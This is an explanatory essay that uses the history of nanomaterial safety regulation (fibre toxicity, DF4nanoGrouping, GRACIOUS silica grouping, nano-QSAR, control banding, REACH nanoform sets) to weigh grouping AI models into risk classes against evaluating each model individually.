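# Grouping AI models into risk classes or testing each one separately: what the nanomaterials debate shows

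## The choice between grouping and individual testing

Regulators can assess the safety of each product on its own evidence, which is called individual testing, or they can group products that share stated properties and use evidence about some members of the class to judge the rest. Individual testing is slow and expensive. Grouping is quick, but it misjudges any product that behaves unlike the rest of its class. Regulators of engineered nanomaterials have argued over this choice since the early 2000s. People who evaluate AI models now face it too, because developers release and modify models faster than anyone can test them thoroughly.

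### One substance, many materials

A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and a nanomaterial consists of particles roughly 1 to 100 nanometres across. Engineered nanomaterials are manufactured on purpose, unlike those that occur in smoke or volcanic ash. A substance in nanoscale form has far more surface for its weight than the same substance in bulk, so it may react faster, conduct differently or interact with living tissue in new ways. *25 years of research and regulation* (Rasmussen, Sayre and colleagues, 2025) notes that size is the only feature all nanomaterials share. The 100-nanometre limit is partly a legal convenience, and the US Food and Drug Administration looks at products with structures up to 1,000 nanometres. Some nanoparticles can pass from the lungs into the blood and reach other organs, which larger particles cannot do. Nanoscale metals and metal oxides have proved more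 toxic than coarser particles of the same substances in some cases but not in others.

Titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in paint and sunscreen, shows how little a regulator can learn from a substance's name. It crystallises in several forms, chiefly rutile and anatase, and manufacturers also vary the size and shape of the particles and often coat them. Each distinct combination of these properties is a nanoform. In Australia, uncoated anatase particles in some sunscreens reacted with light and degraded the paint on new steel roofs where workers with sunscreen on their hands had touched the metal. This damage is not evidence that the sunscreens harm skin, but it does suggest that two products labelled "titanium dioxide" can contain materials that behave quite differently.

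A manufacturer who can choose among five sizes, three shapes, two crystal forms and four coatings could make 120 nanoforms of one chemical. Rasmussen and colleagues note that regulators may therefore need more than one dataset per chemical composition, which departs from the usual practice in chemical safety law.

In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering advised regulators to treat chemicals in nanoparticle form as new chemicals. That advice distinguishes a chemical's nanoscale form from its bulk form. It doesn't settle whether a matrix of measurable properties, such as size, shape and coating, can identify which of the 120 variants are likely to be toxic, or whether each variant must be tested individually.

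### What it would cost to test everything

Choi, Ramachandran and Kandlikar (2009), in *The Impact of Toxicity Testing Costs on Nanomaterial Regulation*, estimated that individually testing the nanomaterials then existing in the United States would cost between $249 million and $1.18 billion. The low figure assumes that most of the materials are safe and need only simple screening tests, while the high figure assumes that all of them need long-term studies in live animals. Choi and colleagues calculated that thorough testing of all existing materials would take 34 to 53 years if industry spent a plausible share of its research budget on it.

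The inputs were rough. According to Nanowerk's *Calculating the costs of testing for nanotechnology risks* (2009), the researchers gathered information on 329 American nanotechnology firms. Firms did not publish what they spent on nanomaterials or on testing them for hazards, so the researchers used hypothetical scenarios in which spending varied with firm size. They took the price of each test from data included in REACH, the European Union's main chemicals law.

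If testing costs $1.18 billion and takes 34 to 53 years, the industry would spend about $22 million to $35 million a year. At that rate, the cheap programme would take roughly 7 to 11 years. The durations are less certain than the costs because they depend on a guess about corporate budgets, and doubling the annual spending would halve the time needed.

The number of materials was also uncertain. In a companion paper, *Review of the OSHA Framework for Oversight of Occupational Environments*, Choi and Ramachandran (2009) cited a database of 265 nanomaterials. They called this a lower bound because the database left out roughly a third of the 190 manufacturers identified, which had given no detailed description of their particles. If the cost study used a count near 265, its estimates come to about $4.5 million per material for thorough testing and a little under $1 million for screening.

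Legal Planet's *Getting Serious About Toxicity Testing* (2009) described a widespread fear that comprehensive testing would discourage innovation, especially in the small firms where many nanomaterials originate, and said the new estimate had added to it. Choi and colleagues, who produced the estimate, favoured tiered testing, in which a material faces more demanding tests only if there is reason to worry about it. Technology Law Source's *The Impact of Toxicity Testing Costs on Nanomaterial Regulation* (2009) quotes their finding that a less stringent policy that still took the health risks seriously would cut total costs by about 40%. The three researchers had also asked whether industry could take over the testing from American agencies that lacked the money for it. In Nanowerk's *Study suggests new regulations needed to govern nanotechnology risks* (2009), Kandlikar acknowledged that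 REACH puts the burden of proof on industry, but praised its tiered approach for using scarce resources efficiently.

The $1.18 billion figure is no longer current. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which sets the test methods that many countries accept from one another, has since written or adapted a series of them for nanomaterials. Laboratories have also found cheaper ways to screen. In *A Multi-Stakeholder Perspective on the Use of Alternative Test Strategies*, a report on a January 2013 workshop, Nel, Nasser and colleagues describe screening 24 nanomaterials in a single assay. They suggest grouping materials by such results and then running animal studies on selected members of each group.

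In their 2009 estimate, Choi and colleagues warned that the delays would grow as new materials arrived, and they were probably right. *Towards a more effective and efficient governance and regulation of nanomaterials* also finds a large gap between the time a new nanomaterial takes to reach the market and the time a full risk assessment takes.

### The terms, explained with mushrooms

Toxicologists distinguish between hazard, exposure and risk, and wild mushrooms illustrate the difference. A *hazard* is the harm a thing can do. The death cap mushroom, for example, contains toxins that destroy the liver. *Exposure* is how much contact people have with the thing, which for a mushroom means how much they eat. *Risk* combines the two, so a death cap poses very little risk if nobody picks it.

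An *endpoint* is the particular harm under assessment. Liver failure and an upset stomach are different endpoints, and a mushroom can cause the second without causing the first. A *descriptor* is a measurable property used to assign a thing to a class. Suppose a mushroom picker avoids anything with white gills and a cup at the base of the stem. This rule is a grouping. It excludes the death cap, but it also excludes the grisette, which is edible when cooked. Worse, it allows the deadly galerina, a small brown mushroom that has the same kind of liver toxin but neither feature.

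*Read-across* goes further than avoiding a class. It uses test results from one product, the source, to fill a gap in the data on a similar untested product, the target. For example, a mushroom picker reads across when they find an unfamiliar relative of the death cap and assume it will damage the liver because the death cap does.

*Green Toxicology* quotes the OECD's definition of grouping as a general approach for "considering more than one chemical at the same time", and the European Chemicals Agency's definition of read-across in terms of source and target substances. *Experimental and Computational Nanotoxicology* states the assumption behind both, that materials that look similar in structure or in physical and chemical properties may have comparable toxic effects.

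In *Grouping of nanomaterials to read-across hazard endpoints*, Lamon, Asturiol and colleagues (2018) consider read-across essential if regulators are to assess all forms of nanomaterials in due time and at lower cost. But read-across relies on structural similarity, and they observe that a nanomaterial's structure generally has no unequivocal definition. This makes it hard to decide which nanomaterials are similar, and someone first has to find out which properties affect the hazard.

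Grouping can help assessors plan tests as well as replace them. *Grouping and Read-Across Approaches for Risk Assessment of Nanomaterials* describes three uses for it. First, an assessor can group materials that differ only slightly and design one set of tests to cover them all. Second, an assessor can sort materials into broad groups by a known property, such as how fast particles dissolve, to identify which questions need attention. Third, an assessor can apply a result for one endpoint from a source material to a target material, if there is a sound scientific justification. A mistake in the second use may only lead testers to look in the wrong place first, but a mistake in the third can lead an assessor to judge a harmful material safe.

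### How an AI model comes to have variants

The AI model behind a chatbot is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The developer first trains it on an enormous collection of writing and computer code, adjusting the weights until the model is good at predicting the next piece of text. The result is a *base model*, which can continue almost any text plausibly but does not reliably do what a user asks. *Fine-tuning* is further training that changes the model's behaviour. Developers show it examples of good answers, or reward it for giving them, until it follows instructions and refuses certain requests.

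Deployment changes a model further, because a company puts it in a product with standing instructions and filters. The company often also gives it tools, such as web search or the means to run programs and work through a long task unattended. One base model can therefore lead to many fine-tuned versions, and each version to many products. When a developer publishes the weights, outsiders can make more versions that the developer never sees.

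A safety evaluation of a model starts from a harm, such as help with cyberattacks. The evaluator works out the steps that lead from the model to that harm, builds tasks that represent those steps, runs the model on them and scores the results. Some evaluations measure what the model can do (its *capability*), and others measure what it tends to do (its *propensity*).

According to *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), such a test should be sensitive enough to detect meaningful changes in performance, specific to the risk in question, and rigorous by the standards of measurement science. It should also account for the setting. For example, a test meant to apply to real cyber operations has to allow for incomplete information, noisy inputs and the people involved.

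The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguishes model testing, which scores a model on proxy tasks, from field testing under real-world conditions, and finds that existing work relies heavily on conventional model testing. Scores can also mislead if the test questions were in the model's training data. Testing AI models individually is therefore laborious and still imperfect, and a developer who fine-tunes a model may need to have it tested again.

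The vocabulary of toxicology carries over fairly well:

| Term | For a nanomaterial | For an AI model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variant | Titanium dioxide with a different coating | A fine-tuned version of a base model |
| Endpoint | Lung cancer | Help with cyberattacks |
| Descriptor | Fibre length | Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training |
| Exposure | How much dust workers breathe in | Who can use the model, and with what tools and safeguards |
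| Read-across | Using one form's inhalation study for a similar form | Using an older model's evaluation for its successor |

### Who has compared AI with nanotechnology

In *Navigating the risks and benefits of AI*, a 2023 article in The Conversation, Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley called nanotechnology "the artificial intelligence of its time" and doubted that people in AI were applying its lessons. They were writing about responsible development in general.

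The comparison closest to the question of testing comes from Jennifer Dionne, who wrote the nanoscience study for a Microsoft series on how other fields test for safety. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, Dionne defines the nanoscale more broadly than most regulators do, as anything below 1,000 nanometres, and surveys uses from drug delivery and catalysts to batteries, construction and cosmetics. In the closing episode of the podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation*, Amanda Craig Deckard, who directs public policy in Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, said Dionne's chapter also details how people encounter nanoparticles in chemicals, electronics, medicines and buildings, and how much the risk varies between them.

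Microsoft drew its advice for AI from both this study and one on genome editing. *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* (2025) favours flexible rules fitted to particular uses, and tests of both the model and the finished system. It reports that experts in the two fields found it hard to define risk thresholds in the abstract. In the opening episode of Microsoft's *AI Testing and Evaluation*, Craig Deckard recalled that specialists in fields such as civil aviation could say fairly quickly where their thresholds lay, but the nanoscience and genome-editing experts could not, "because it just depends". Microsoft sells AI and has an interest in flexible rules, but the observation about nanomaterials is sound enough on its own.

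Grouping AI models by their properties may still be useful even if risk depends on use. A threshold for risk includes exposure, but hazard can be more stable. Fibres that injure the lung keep that hazard in every product that contains them, and sealing them inside a tennis racquet reduces only the exposure. Some AI hazards are similar. A model that is good at breaking into computer systems keeps that skill in every product that uses it, unless something blocks it. Other harms, such as a wrong decision about a patient, occur only where someone has put the model in charge of such decisions. A model's properties might predict the first kind of harm but are much less likely to predict the second.

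*What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, which compares AI with chemical regulation more broadly, raises a different doubt. It acknowledges that the analogy is limited because the chemicals to be regulated are a reasonably finite set, while AI models keep proliferating and "minor tweaks can meaningfully change the safety profiles of those models". AI differs much less from nanomaterials in this respect, since a minor tweak such as a new coating can also change their safety. This is the main reason to compare AI with nanomaterials in particular.

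### Classes by use in the EU AI Act

Europe already has legal risk classes for AI, but they don't settle whether models should be grouped or tested individually. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, sorts AI systems into four main tiers. It bans some uses, puts heavy duties on those it calls high-risk, requires transparency in others and leaves the rest largely alone. A system is classed as high-risk mostly because of its purpose. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk because of what it decides and for whom, while the same model inside a video game would normally not be.

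In toxicological terms, these classes mainly concern exposure, that is, where people encounter the system and what it can do to them there. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) goes further, proposing that regulators stop relying on benchmark scores and sort application domains into two tiers, with human intervention mandatory in the upper one.

Grouping AI systems by use can also leave many of them unclassified. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (2025) cites a study by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, which reviewed more than 100 AI systems and judged 18% of them high-risk and 42% low-risk. The institute could not classify the remaining 40%, even with a criterion as simple as what a system is for.

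The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses the Act lists, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

The EU AI Act puts software for ranking job applicants in its high-risk class, whether the software is built on a small, older model or the strongest one available. The Act separately addresses the hazard of the underlying model, meaning what it could do if misused, in its rules for general-purpose models. Training compute is one of the criteria for when those rules apply.

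## How particle properties are used to predict toxicity

Training compute sorts AI models well only if it correlates with the harm they can do. Toxicologists have the same problem with every particle property they use as a descriptor, and have been checking some of these properties against animal studies since the 1970s. A rule about fibre shape has held up well, mostly because researchers understand how the shape leads to disease. General schemes for nanomaterials need many more measurements and have much less supporting evidence.

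### The fibre hypothesis

Asbestos can cause mesothelioma, a cancer of the membrane that covers the lungs and lines the chest. According to *Meta-Analysis of Integrated Proteomic and Transcriptomic Data Discerns Structure–Activity Relationship*, two research teams proposed in the 1970s that shape and durability make asbestos fibres carcinogenic. The World Health Organization later defined the fibres of most concern as those longer than 5 micrometres (a micrometre is 1,000 nanometres), thinner than 3 micrometres, and more than three times as long as they are wide.

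Donaldson, Murphy and colleagues (2010), in *Asbestos, carbon nanotubes and the pleural mesothelium*, explain why these properties matter. A fibre lines up with the airflow, so it travels like a compact particle about three times its width, almost regardless of its length. Thin fibres more than 50 micrometres long can therefore reach the deepest parts of the lung, beyond the airways where tiny moving hairs sweep particles out. There, the lung relies on immune cells called macrophages to swallow particles and carry them away. A rat's lungs clear half of a dose of short fibres in about 60 days. But a macrophage can't stretch around a fibre longer than about 15 micrometres, and its failed attempts inflame the tissue. Durability matters because a fibre that partly dissolves tends to weaken and break into pieces short enough for macrophages to swallow.

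Some inhaled particles also reach the narrow space between the lungs and the chest wall. Donaldson and colleagues hypothesised that short fibres drain out of this space through pores in the lining, while long ones get stuck at the pores and inflame the cells from which mesothelioma develops. How particles get from the lung into this space was unknown.

The most convincing experiments changed only the length of a fibre. Donaldson and colleagues describe one in which researchers milled some long asbestos fibres to shorten them, then had rats breathe the same mass of either long or short fibres for life. The long fibres caused many tumours and much scarring, while the short ones caused almost none, although both were the same mineral.

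The rule also worked for carbon nanotubes, which nobody had in mind in the 1970s. These are cylinders of carbon atoms a few nanometres to a few hundred nanometres wide, and chemically they have little in common with asbestos. Donaldson's team injected them into the abdomens of mice, where the lining resembles that of the chest. Long nanotubes caused at least as much inflammation as long asbestos, while short or tangled ones caused no significant inflammation, which someone who knew only the chemistry would not have predicted.

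Short fibres also inflame the lining if researchers inject enough of them to block the pores. This apparent exception fits the mechanism. Because toxicologists know what the pores do, they can explain when a safe length stops being safe, which they could not do from a correlation between length and tumours alone.

Research on nanotubes has since added rigidity to the list. A fibre that bends easily is easier for a macrophage to engulf. Wylie and Korchevskiy (2025), in *Critical values for dimensional parameters of mesotheliomagenic mineral fibers*, calculated rigidity from the theory of buckling, in which the force needed to buckle a rod follows the relation

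force ∝ E × d⁴ / L²

where E is the stiffness of the material, d the width and L the length. Doubling the width makes a fibre 16 times harder to buckle, and doubling the length makes it four times easier. Length therefore has two opposite effects, since a longer fibre is harder to swallow but also bends more readily.

Wylie and Korchevskiy compiled 72 animal experiments on nanotubes with several concentric walls. The materials that caused mesothelioma averaged more than 2 micrometres long and at least about 37 nanometres wide, and scored above 0.05 on the researchers' rigidity index. For example, nanotubes averaging 10.2 micrometres by 40 nanometres caused mesothelioma after injection into the abdomen, while nanotubes averaging 3 micrometres by 15 nanometres did not.

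These cut-offs describe what a nanotube needs to cause mesothelioma, but meeting them doesn't guarantee the disease. One product, Mitsui-7, caused mesothelioma in several experiments but neither cancer nor scarring in another that used a different route of exposure. The cut-offs also apply only to mesothelioma. Two materials that caused lung cancer were 7.4 and 13.5 nanometres wide and fell well below the rigidity threshold, so an assessor who used the cut-offs to declare thin nanotubes harmless would have been wrong about both. Wylie and Korchevskiy also had to assume a stiffness for most of the materials, and an error in that assumption could shift the index tenfold.

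The length at which fibres become dangerous is less certain than the mechanism. *Carbon Nanotubes and Other Engineered Nanoparticles Induced Pathophysiology on Mesothelial Cells* gives 5 micrometres as the estimated length at which fibres start to lodge in the chest lining, based on experiments with silver wires of known length. It gives 10 micrometres as the length beyond which macrophages cannot fully engulf them. Part of the disagreement probably comes from averages, because a sample that averages 3 micrometres contains some much longer fibres. In *Grouping MWCNTs based on their similar potential to cause pulmonary hazard*, two thick, needle-like nanotubes averaged 5.7 and 4 micrometres, which put them on opposite sides of a 5-micrometre threshold. The assessors still judged them acceptably similar, and called for a comparison of the full range of lengths in each sample.

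### DF4nanoGrouping: four groups in three tiers

Most nanomaterials are not fibres, and no single property predicts their toxicity as well as length does for fibres. A task force of the European Centre for Ecotoxicology and Toxicology of Chemicals therefore combined several properties in a scheme called DF4nanoGrouping. *Safety assessment of nanomaterials using an advanced decision-making framework, the DF4nanoGrouping* (Landsiedel, Ma-Hock and colleagues, 2017) describes how the scheme works. Four of the paper's five authors worked at the chemical company BASF.

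An assessor uses the scheme to sort each material into one of four groups. *Soluble* materials dissolve, so their toxicity is mainly that of the dissolved substance, and the assessor can read across from existing data on it. *Biopersistent high aspect ratio* materials are durable fibres, which the assessor judges by the fibre hypothesis. *Passive* materials harm rats only at doses so large that they overwhelm the lungs' ability to clear dust of any kind. *Active* materials do some specific damage and need closer investigation.

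The tests come in three tiers. Tier 1 covers intrinsic properties, which change little from one setting to another. Tier 2 covers behaviour in biological fluids and effects on cells in a dish. Tier 3 is a short animal study in which rats breathe the material for six hours a day for five days, and researchers then observe them for 4 to 13 weeks.

| Tier | Measurement | Cut-off | Group it points to |
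| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Solubility in water | Above 100 mg per litre | Soluble |
| 1 | Shape | Over 5 micrometres long, under 3 wide, length more than 3 times width | Biopersistent high aspect ratio |
| 1 | Composition | At least 0.1% of an ingredient with a legal hazard classification for effects throughout the body | Active |
| 2 | Dissolution in biological fluids | Above 100 mg per litre | Soluble |
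| 2 | Surface reactivity | At least 10% of that of manganese oxide | Active |
| 2 | Dispersion | Clumps of fewer than 3 particles on average, or under 100 nanometres across | Active, or high aspect ratio for fibres |
| 2 | Effects on lung cells | At 10 micrograms per square centimetre or less | Active |
| 3 | Highest concentration in air that does not harm rats | 10 mg per cubic metre or more | Passive |
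| 3 | Highest concentration in air that does not harm rats | Below 10 mg per cubic metre | Active, or high aspect ratio for fibres |
| 3 | Time for the lungs to clear half the material | Under 40 days | Soluble |

Before the animal study, a material goes into the passive group only because it has shown none of the warning signs in the table. This is weaker evidence than a mechanism, because the material could be harmful in a way that none of the tests detect.

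The task force tried the scheme on 25 materials, including metal oxides, silicas, pigments and several forms of carbon. The first two tiers put 22 of them in the right group without animal testing. The other three looked active but were passive in rats, so the first two tiers missed none of the harmful materials. One of the three was a silica with a phosphate coating, which had raised concern because it dispersed so well, and another was a blue pigment that had affected macrophages in a dish. The third, a form of graphite, counted as active only because the laboratory could not measure its surface reactivity.

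False alarms are the less serious kind of error, since they lead only to an unnecessary rat study. But 25 materials is a small sample. Even if all 25 had been harmful, a scheme that missed 11% of harmful materials would still have a 5% chance of missing none of them. Several of the materials were harmless, so the results don't rule out an even higher miss rate.

The trial was not fully independent either. The researchers adjusted some of the scheme's thresholds after seeing its results, for instance to include durable fibres shorter than 5 micrometres in the high aspect ratio group. They had also used more than 30 earlier rat studies of the same five-day design to set the 10 mg boundary between passive and active materials. The available 90-day studies agreed with the groups, but some materials had no such study.

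In one cell test, researchers exposed rat macrophages to 20 materials and measured four signs of damage or inflammation. They classed a material as active if it triggered at least two of these signs at a realistic dose, and as passive otherwise. Used alone, the test agreed with the rat studies on 19 of the 20 materials and wrongly classed the other as active. It plausibly works because inhaled particles mostly end up in macrophages.

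### GRACIOUS and the case of ingested silica

With DF4nanoGrouping, an assessor sorts every material into one of the same four groups. GRACIOUS, a project funded by the European Union, starts instead with a reason to expect particular nanoforms to behave alike. *A framework for grouping and read-across of nanomaterials* (Stone, Gottardo and colleagues, 2020) calls this reason a grouping hypothesis. It covers the particles' physical and chemical properties, how they move through the body or the environment, and their toxic effects. The project wrote more than 35 hypotheses in advance. Each comes with a decision tree of experiments, starting with simple laboratory tests and moving to more realistic cell models or animal data if necessary. The assessor then accepts or rejects the hypothesis for a stated purpose and endpoint.

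*Grouping of orally ingested silica nanomaterials via use of an integrated approach* (Di Cristo, Ude and colleagues, 2022) tries this on silica, which people swallow in food additives, toothpaste and medicines. It covers seven nanoforms. Two were standard test materials, NM-200 and NM-203. Three were silicas made in liquid suspension, one uncoated, one coated with silane and one coated with aluminate. The last two were mesoporous (full of tiny holes). The largest particles were about 15 times as wide as the smallest, and surface area per gram varied ninefold.

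The researchers first measured how fast the particles dissolved in artificial saliva, stomach fluid and intestinal fluid. Half of each of the seven silicas dissolved within 7 to 50 hours, which put them all in the "gradually dissolving" class, whose upper limit is 60 hours. All seven were also in this class when tested in a fluid that imitates the acidic compartments inside cells, where the range is 48 to 1,440 hours.

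Copper oxide, which the researchers included as a known toxic material, took about 3 hours to dissolve in the digestive fluids, which put it in the same class as the silicas. Dissolution rate alone therefore could not separate a harmful material from a harmless one, and only helped the researchers decide which hypotheses to test.

One hypothesis was about damage to the gut itself. The team exposed intestinal cells to the silicas for a day, and then exposed a more realistic model, made of three cell types, every day for five days. They measured cell survival, leakage through the cell layer and release of IL-8, a protein that signals inflammation. Copper oxide was harmful on all three measures. The silicas had no significant effect, except that the silane-coated one caused a very small rise in IL-8 in the first test but not in the more realistic model.

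Di Cristo and colleagues compared the silicas in pairs to decide whether they were similar enough to group, using a statistical score from 0 to 1 and treating 0.7 or more as highly similar. A few pairs scored slightly lower in the simple cell test, but the differences disappeared in the three-cell model. Published animal studies were consistent with the cell tests. For example, rats that swallowed NM-203 for 90 days had no significant damage to the small intestine. The researchers accepted the grouping and used read-across to conclude that the untested silicas were also unlikely to damage the gut.

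Di Cristo and colleagues left out one unfavourable result, from another team's experiment in which a mesoporous silica caused inflammation and cell death in the intestines of mice after 14 daily doses. They excluded it because the silica's reported surface area, around 40,000 square metres per gram, was about 25 times that of their own mesoporous silicas. That figure is probably a mistake, because it is several times higher than any known porous solid can reach. If the real value was ordinary, the study should have been included in the comparison, and the case for treating mesoporous silica as harmless to the gut is weaker than it looks.

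The other hypothesis concerned harm to organs beyond the gut, mainly the liver. The team tested six of the silicas on liver cells. Cell survival separated the uncoated and aluminate-coated silicas from the other four. Activity of the gene for IL-8 separated only the uncoated silica from the rest. Levels of the IL-8 protein put the silane-coated and mesoporous silicas in one group and the remaining four in another. None of these divisions matched the groups formed by dissolution rate.

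The animal evidence was also mixed. Mice that drank NM-200 for 18 months developed liver inflammation, and rats that swallowed NM-203 for 90 days had liver changes. Rats given a silica similar to the uncoated one showed no ill effects after 28 days, even at a far higher dose. The seven silicas form a reasonable class for another kind of harm, but Di Cristo and colleagues declined to group them for this endpoint and recommended more advanced tests or case-by-case assessment.

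### Predicting toxicity with an equation

Another approach is to fit an equation that links a descriptor directly to a measured effect. Toxicologists call this a quantitative structure–activity relationship, or QSAR. A well-known example is the model that Puzyn, Rasulev and colleagues (2011), in *Using nano-QSAR to predict the cytotoxicity of metal oxide nanoparticles*, built for the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. It has the form

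log(1/EC₅₀) = a − b × ΔH

EC₅₀ is the concentration of particles that produces half of the maximum toxic effect, so the left-hand side of the equation is larger for more toxic materials. The descriptor ΔH is the energy needed to turn the metal into positively charged ions. Willighagen (2011) plotted it against toxicity in *Nanotoxicity from Ionization Enthalpy*. The constants a and b come from fitting the line to data. According to the model, an oxide is more toxic if its metal needs less energy to form ions.

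This agrees with an earlier model of seven metal oxides, described on Encyclopedia.pub, in which oxides with more highly charged metal ions were less toxic to the same bacterium. Forming an ion with a higher charge takes more energy, so the two descriptors overlap.

Puzyn and colleagues fitted their line to ten oxides. The data archive that Piir (2014) compiled for the model gives an R² of 0.849, so the single descriptor accounts for about 85% of the variation in toxicity among the ten. The typical error is 0.209 on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 1.6 in concentration.

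The tests on new materials are harder to interpret because they involved only seven oxides, in sets of three and four. For the set of three, R² was 1.000, but the typical error was 0.33, a factor of about 2.1, so the predictions were less accurate than for the original ten. With so few points, a high R² means only that the predictions rose and fell together with the measurements.

The model also covers only metal oxides resembling the ones in the data, and it predicts harm to bacteria, which have no lungs or immune cells. More importantly, ΔH depends on the metal and the charge of its ions, not on the size, shape or coating of the particle, so the equation would predict the same toxicity for all 120 of the hypothetical titanium dioxide nanoforms described earlier. It may help to choose between substances, but it can't show which variants of one substance are dangerous.

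Some models use particle properties to predict toxicity. The review by Lamon and colleagues describes one that sorts particles into four groups by how strongly they inflame the lungs. Its developers built it from 25 rodent studies of 18 particles and tested it on six more. The most useful properties were density, surface area and diameter. Lamon's team also used six forms of titanium dioxide to predict whether two others would damage DNA in a cell test, and found that a coating was likely to affect the result.

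### Control banding in the workplace

Employers often have to protect workers before anyone has good toxicity data. One method is control banding, in which the employer assigns the material to a hazard band and the job to an exposure band. The two bands together determine the precautions, which range from ordinary ventilation to full enclosure and specialist advice.

Researchers at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health compared the eight banding tools then available for nanomaterials. Dunn, Eastlake and colleagues (2018), in *Control Banding Tools for Engineered Nanoparticles*, applied each tool to six materials in the same imaginary workplace, where a few employees handled about 50 grams of dry powder a day for up to four hours. Five of the tools gave these levels, with higher numbers meaning stricter precautions:

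| Material | CB Nanotool (1–4) | EC Guidance (1–4) | NanoSafer (1–5) | ANSES and ISO tools (1–5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silica | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Titanium dioxide | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Silver | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Carbon nanotubes | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Graphene | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Nanocellulose | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

CB Nanotool rated silica lowest of the six materials, while the EC Guidance gave it the highest possible rating. The French ANSES tool and the ISO tool put every material in the top band. That is safe, but it doesn't help an employer decide which material needs the most care.

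The tools gave different results mainly because they combine hazard data differently. The International Agency for Research on Cancer has classed inhaled titanium dioxide as possibly carcinogenic, and in several of the tools that finding alone puts the material in the highest hazard class. CB Nanotool adds up scores for many kinds of hazard, so no single finding decides the result.

Tools also differ in how they treat missing information. CB Nanotool gives an unknown property 75% of the maximum score, while the ANSES and ISO tools default to the highest hazard band. Another tool, GoodNanoGuide, put silica, silver, graphene and nanocellulose in its highest hazard group because little was known about them. It put carbon nanotubes in a lower group because researchers had studied them more, even though much of what those studies had found was alarming.

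Dunn and colleagues also compared the results with exposure limits that various bodies had proposed for the same materials. The tools generally recommended protection at least as strict as these limits, although CB Nanotool was more lenient for silver. The comparison is a fairly weak test, since the proposed limits for carbon nanotubes differed by a factor of 100 or more. *A comparison of control banding tools for nanomaterials*, which examined four of the tools, found that they disagreed with experimental data and with each other.

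Control banding can still be worthwhile, because unnecessary ventilation is a much smaller problem than lung disease. Its record supports using rough classes to choose precautions, but not to judge how toxic a material is.

### Why the predictions go wrong

A particle's properties can change once it enters the body, and a measurement taken at the factory would miss these changes. In the silica study, particles mostly 10 to 14 nanometres wide formed clumps of 100 to 2,000 nanometres within a day in the liquid used to grow cells. Rasmussen and colleagues note that particles in a biological fluid also pick up a layer of other molecules, called a corona, so cells may never touch the original surface. Barium sulfate barely dissolves in water, but Landsiedel and colleagues cite strong indications that it partly dissolves in the lungs after inhalation.

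Assessors can deal with this by measuring particles in realistic fluids and cell models, as they do in DF4nanoGrouping and GRACIOUS, but the descriptors then become test results themselves. Assessors can read a fibre's length off a microscope image, but they can learn a material's effect on macrophages only by experimenting on that material. The more a scheme depends on such descriptors, the closer it comes to individual testing, although cell tests are still much cheaper and faster than long animal studies.

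Conflicting data make it hard to know what a scheme should predict. Longhin, Rios-Mondragon and colleagues (2024), in *Hazard assessment of nanomaterials*, note contradictory findings on whether titanium dioxide damages DNA and on the anti-inflammatory effects of cerium dioxide. Some of these studies probably disagree because they tested different nanoforms under the same name. In others, the particles may have interfered with the test. Landsiedel and colleagues mention that some nanomaterials bind to an enzyme that laboratories measure as a sign of cell damage, which can distort the result. Results can also depend on which cells are used. *Experimental and Computational Nanotoxicology* describes particles that harmed lung cells grown with immune cells but not the same lung cells grown alone.

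Better methods can remove some of the confusion. Longhin and colleagues tested three forms each of cerium dioxide, titanium dioxide and silver under identical conditions, and three methods of measuring cell damage gave consistent results. Only one of the nine forms damaged DNA. A computer analysis of the particles' properties identified the biologically active forms, and the ratio of length to width was again among the properties that mattered.

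The shortage of tested materials is harder to fix. DF4nanoGrouping had 25 materials, the silica case had seven and the bacterial equation had 17 in total, while one database listed 5,224 products containing nanoparticles on the European market in January 2022. Rasmussen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that QSAR models, grouping and read-across had generally not yet been validated for nanomaterials, and that suitable datasets for validating them were hard to find. Building those datasets means testing many more materials individually, including those a scheme would label harmless, because the most dangerous errors would be toxic materials labelled harmless.

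## When nanomaterials may share one safety assessment

Regulators have had to make decisions about nanomaterials without the datasets that would validate a grouping scheme. The European Union lets a company assess several nanoforms together if it can show that the differences between them don't affect safety. The United States reviews new nanomaterials one at a time, but its regulators often have no test results for the material under review and rely on results for a similar one.

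### Sets of similar nanoforms

Under REACH, a company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and supply safety data. Since January 2020, the company has also had to report each nanoform of the substance. ECHA's *Appendix for nanoforms applicable to the Guidance on Registration and Substance Identification* (2022) treats particles as a new nanoform if their size, shape, crystal structure, surface treatment or surface area changes beyond the normal variation between batches. It also counts almost identical particles as two nanoforms if they come from different manufacturing processes.

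A company with many nanoforms can register them together as a "set of similar nanoforms". It must state the boundaries of the set for each property, such as the smallest and largest particles covered. It must also show with data that variation within those boundaries does not change the assessment of hazard, exposure or risk. A nanoform can belong to only one set.

The members of a set need not be equally toxic. If toxicity rises gradually as particles get smaller, the company can test the smallest nanoform and apply the result to all of them. This overstates the hazard of the larger ones but doesn't understate the hazard of any. The members can also have different uses, but the company must then show that every member is safe in each of those uses, even if nobody uses it that way yet.

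ECHA's defaults put some nanoforms in separate sets from the start, and a company needs evidence to combine them:

| Property | Nanoforms that start in separate sets | What could justify combining them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shape | Roughly round, elongated and plate-like particles, and mixtures of these | Only a slight difference in proportions, such as length-to-width ratios of 3:1 and 4:1 |
| Crystal structure | Rutile and anatase, or crystalline and non-crystalline forms | Evidence that the structures are equally hazardous, or that the particles dissolve readily |
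| Surface treatment | Treated and untreated particles, and particles with different treatments | For different treatments, similar chemistry and coverage, with no difference in toxicity or in movement through the body |
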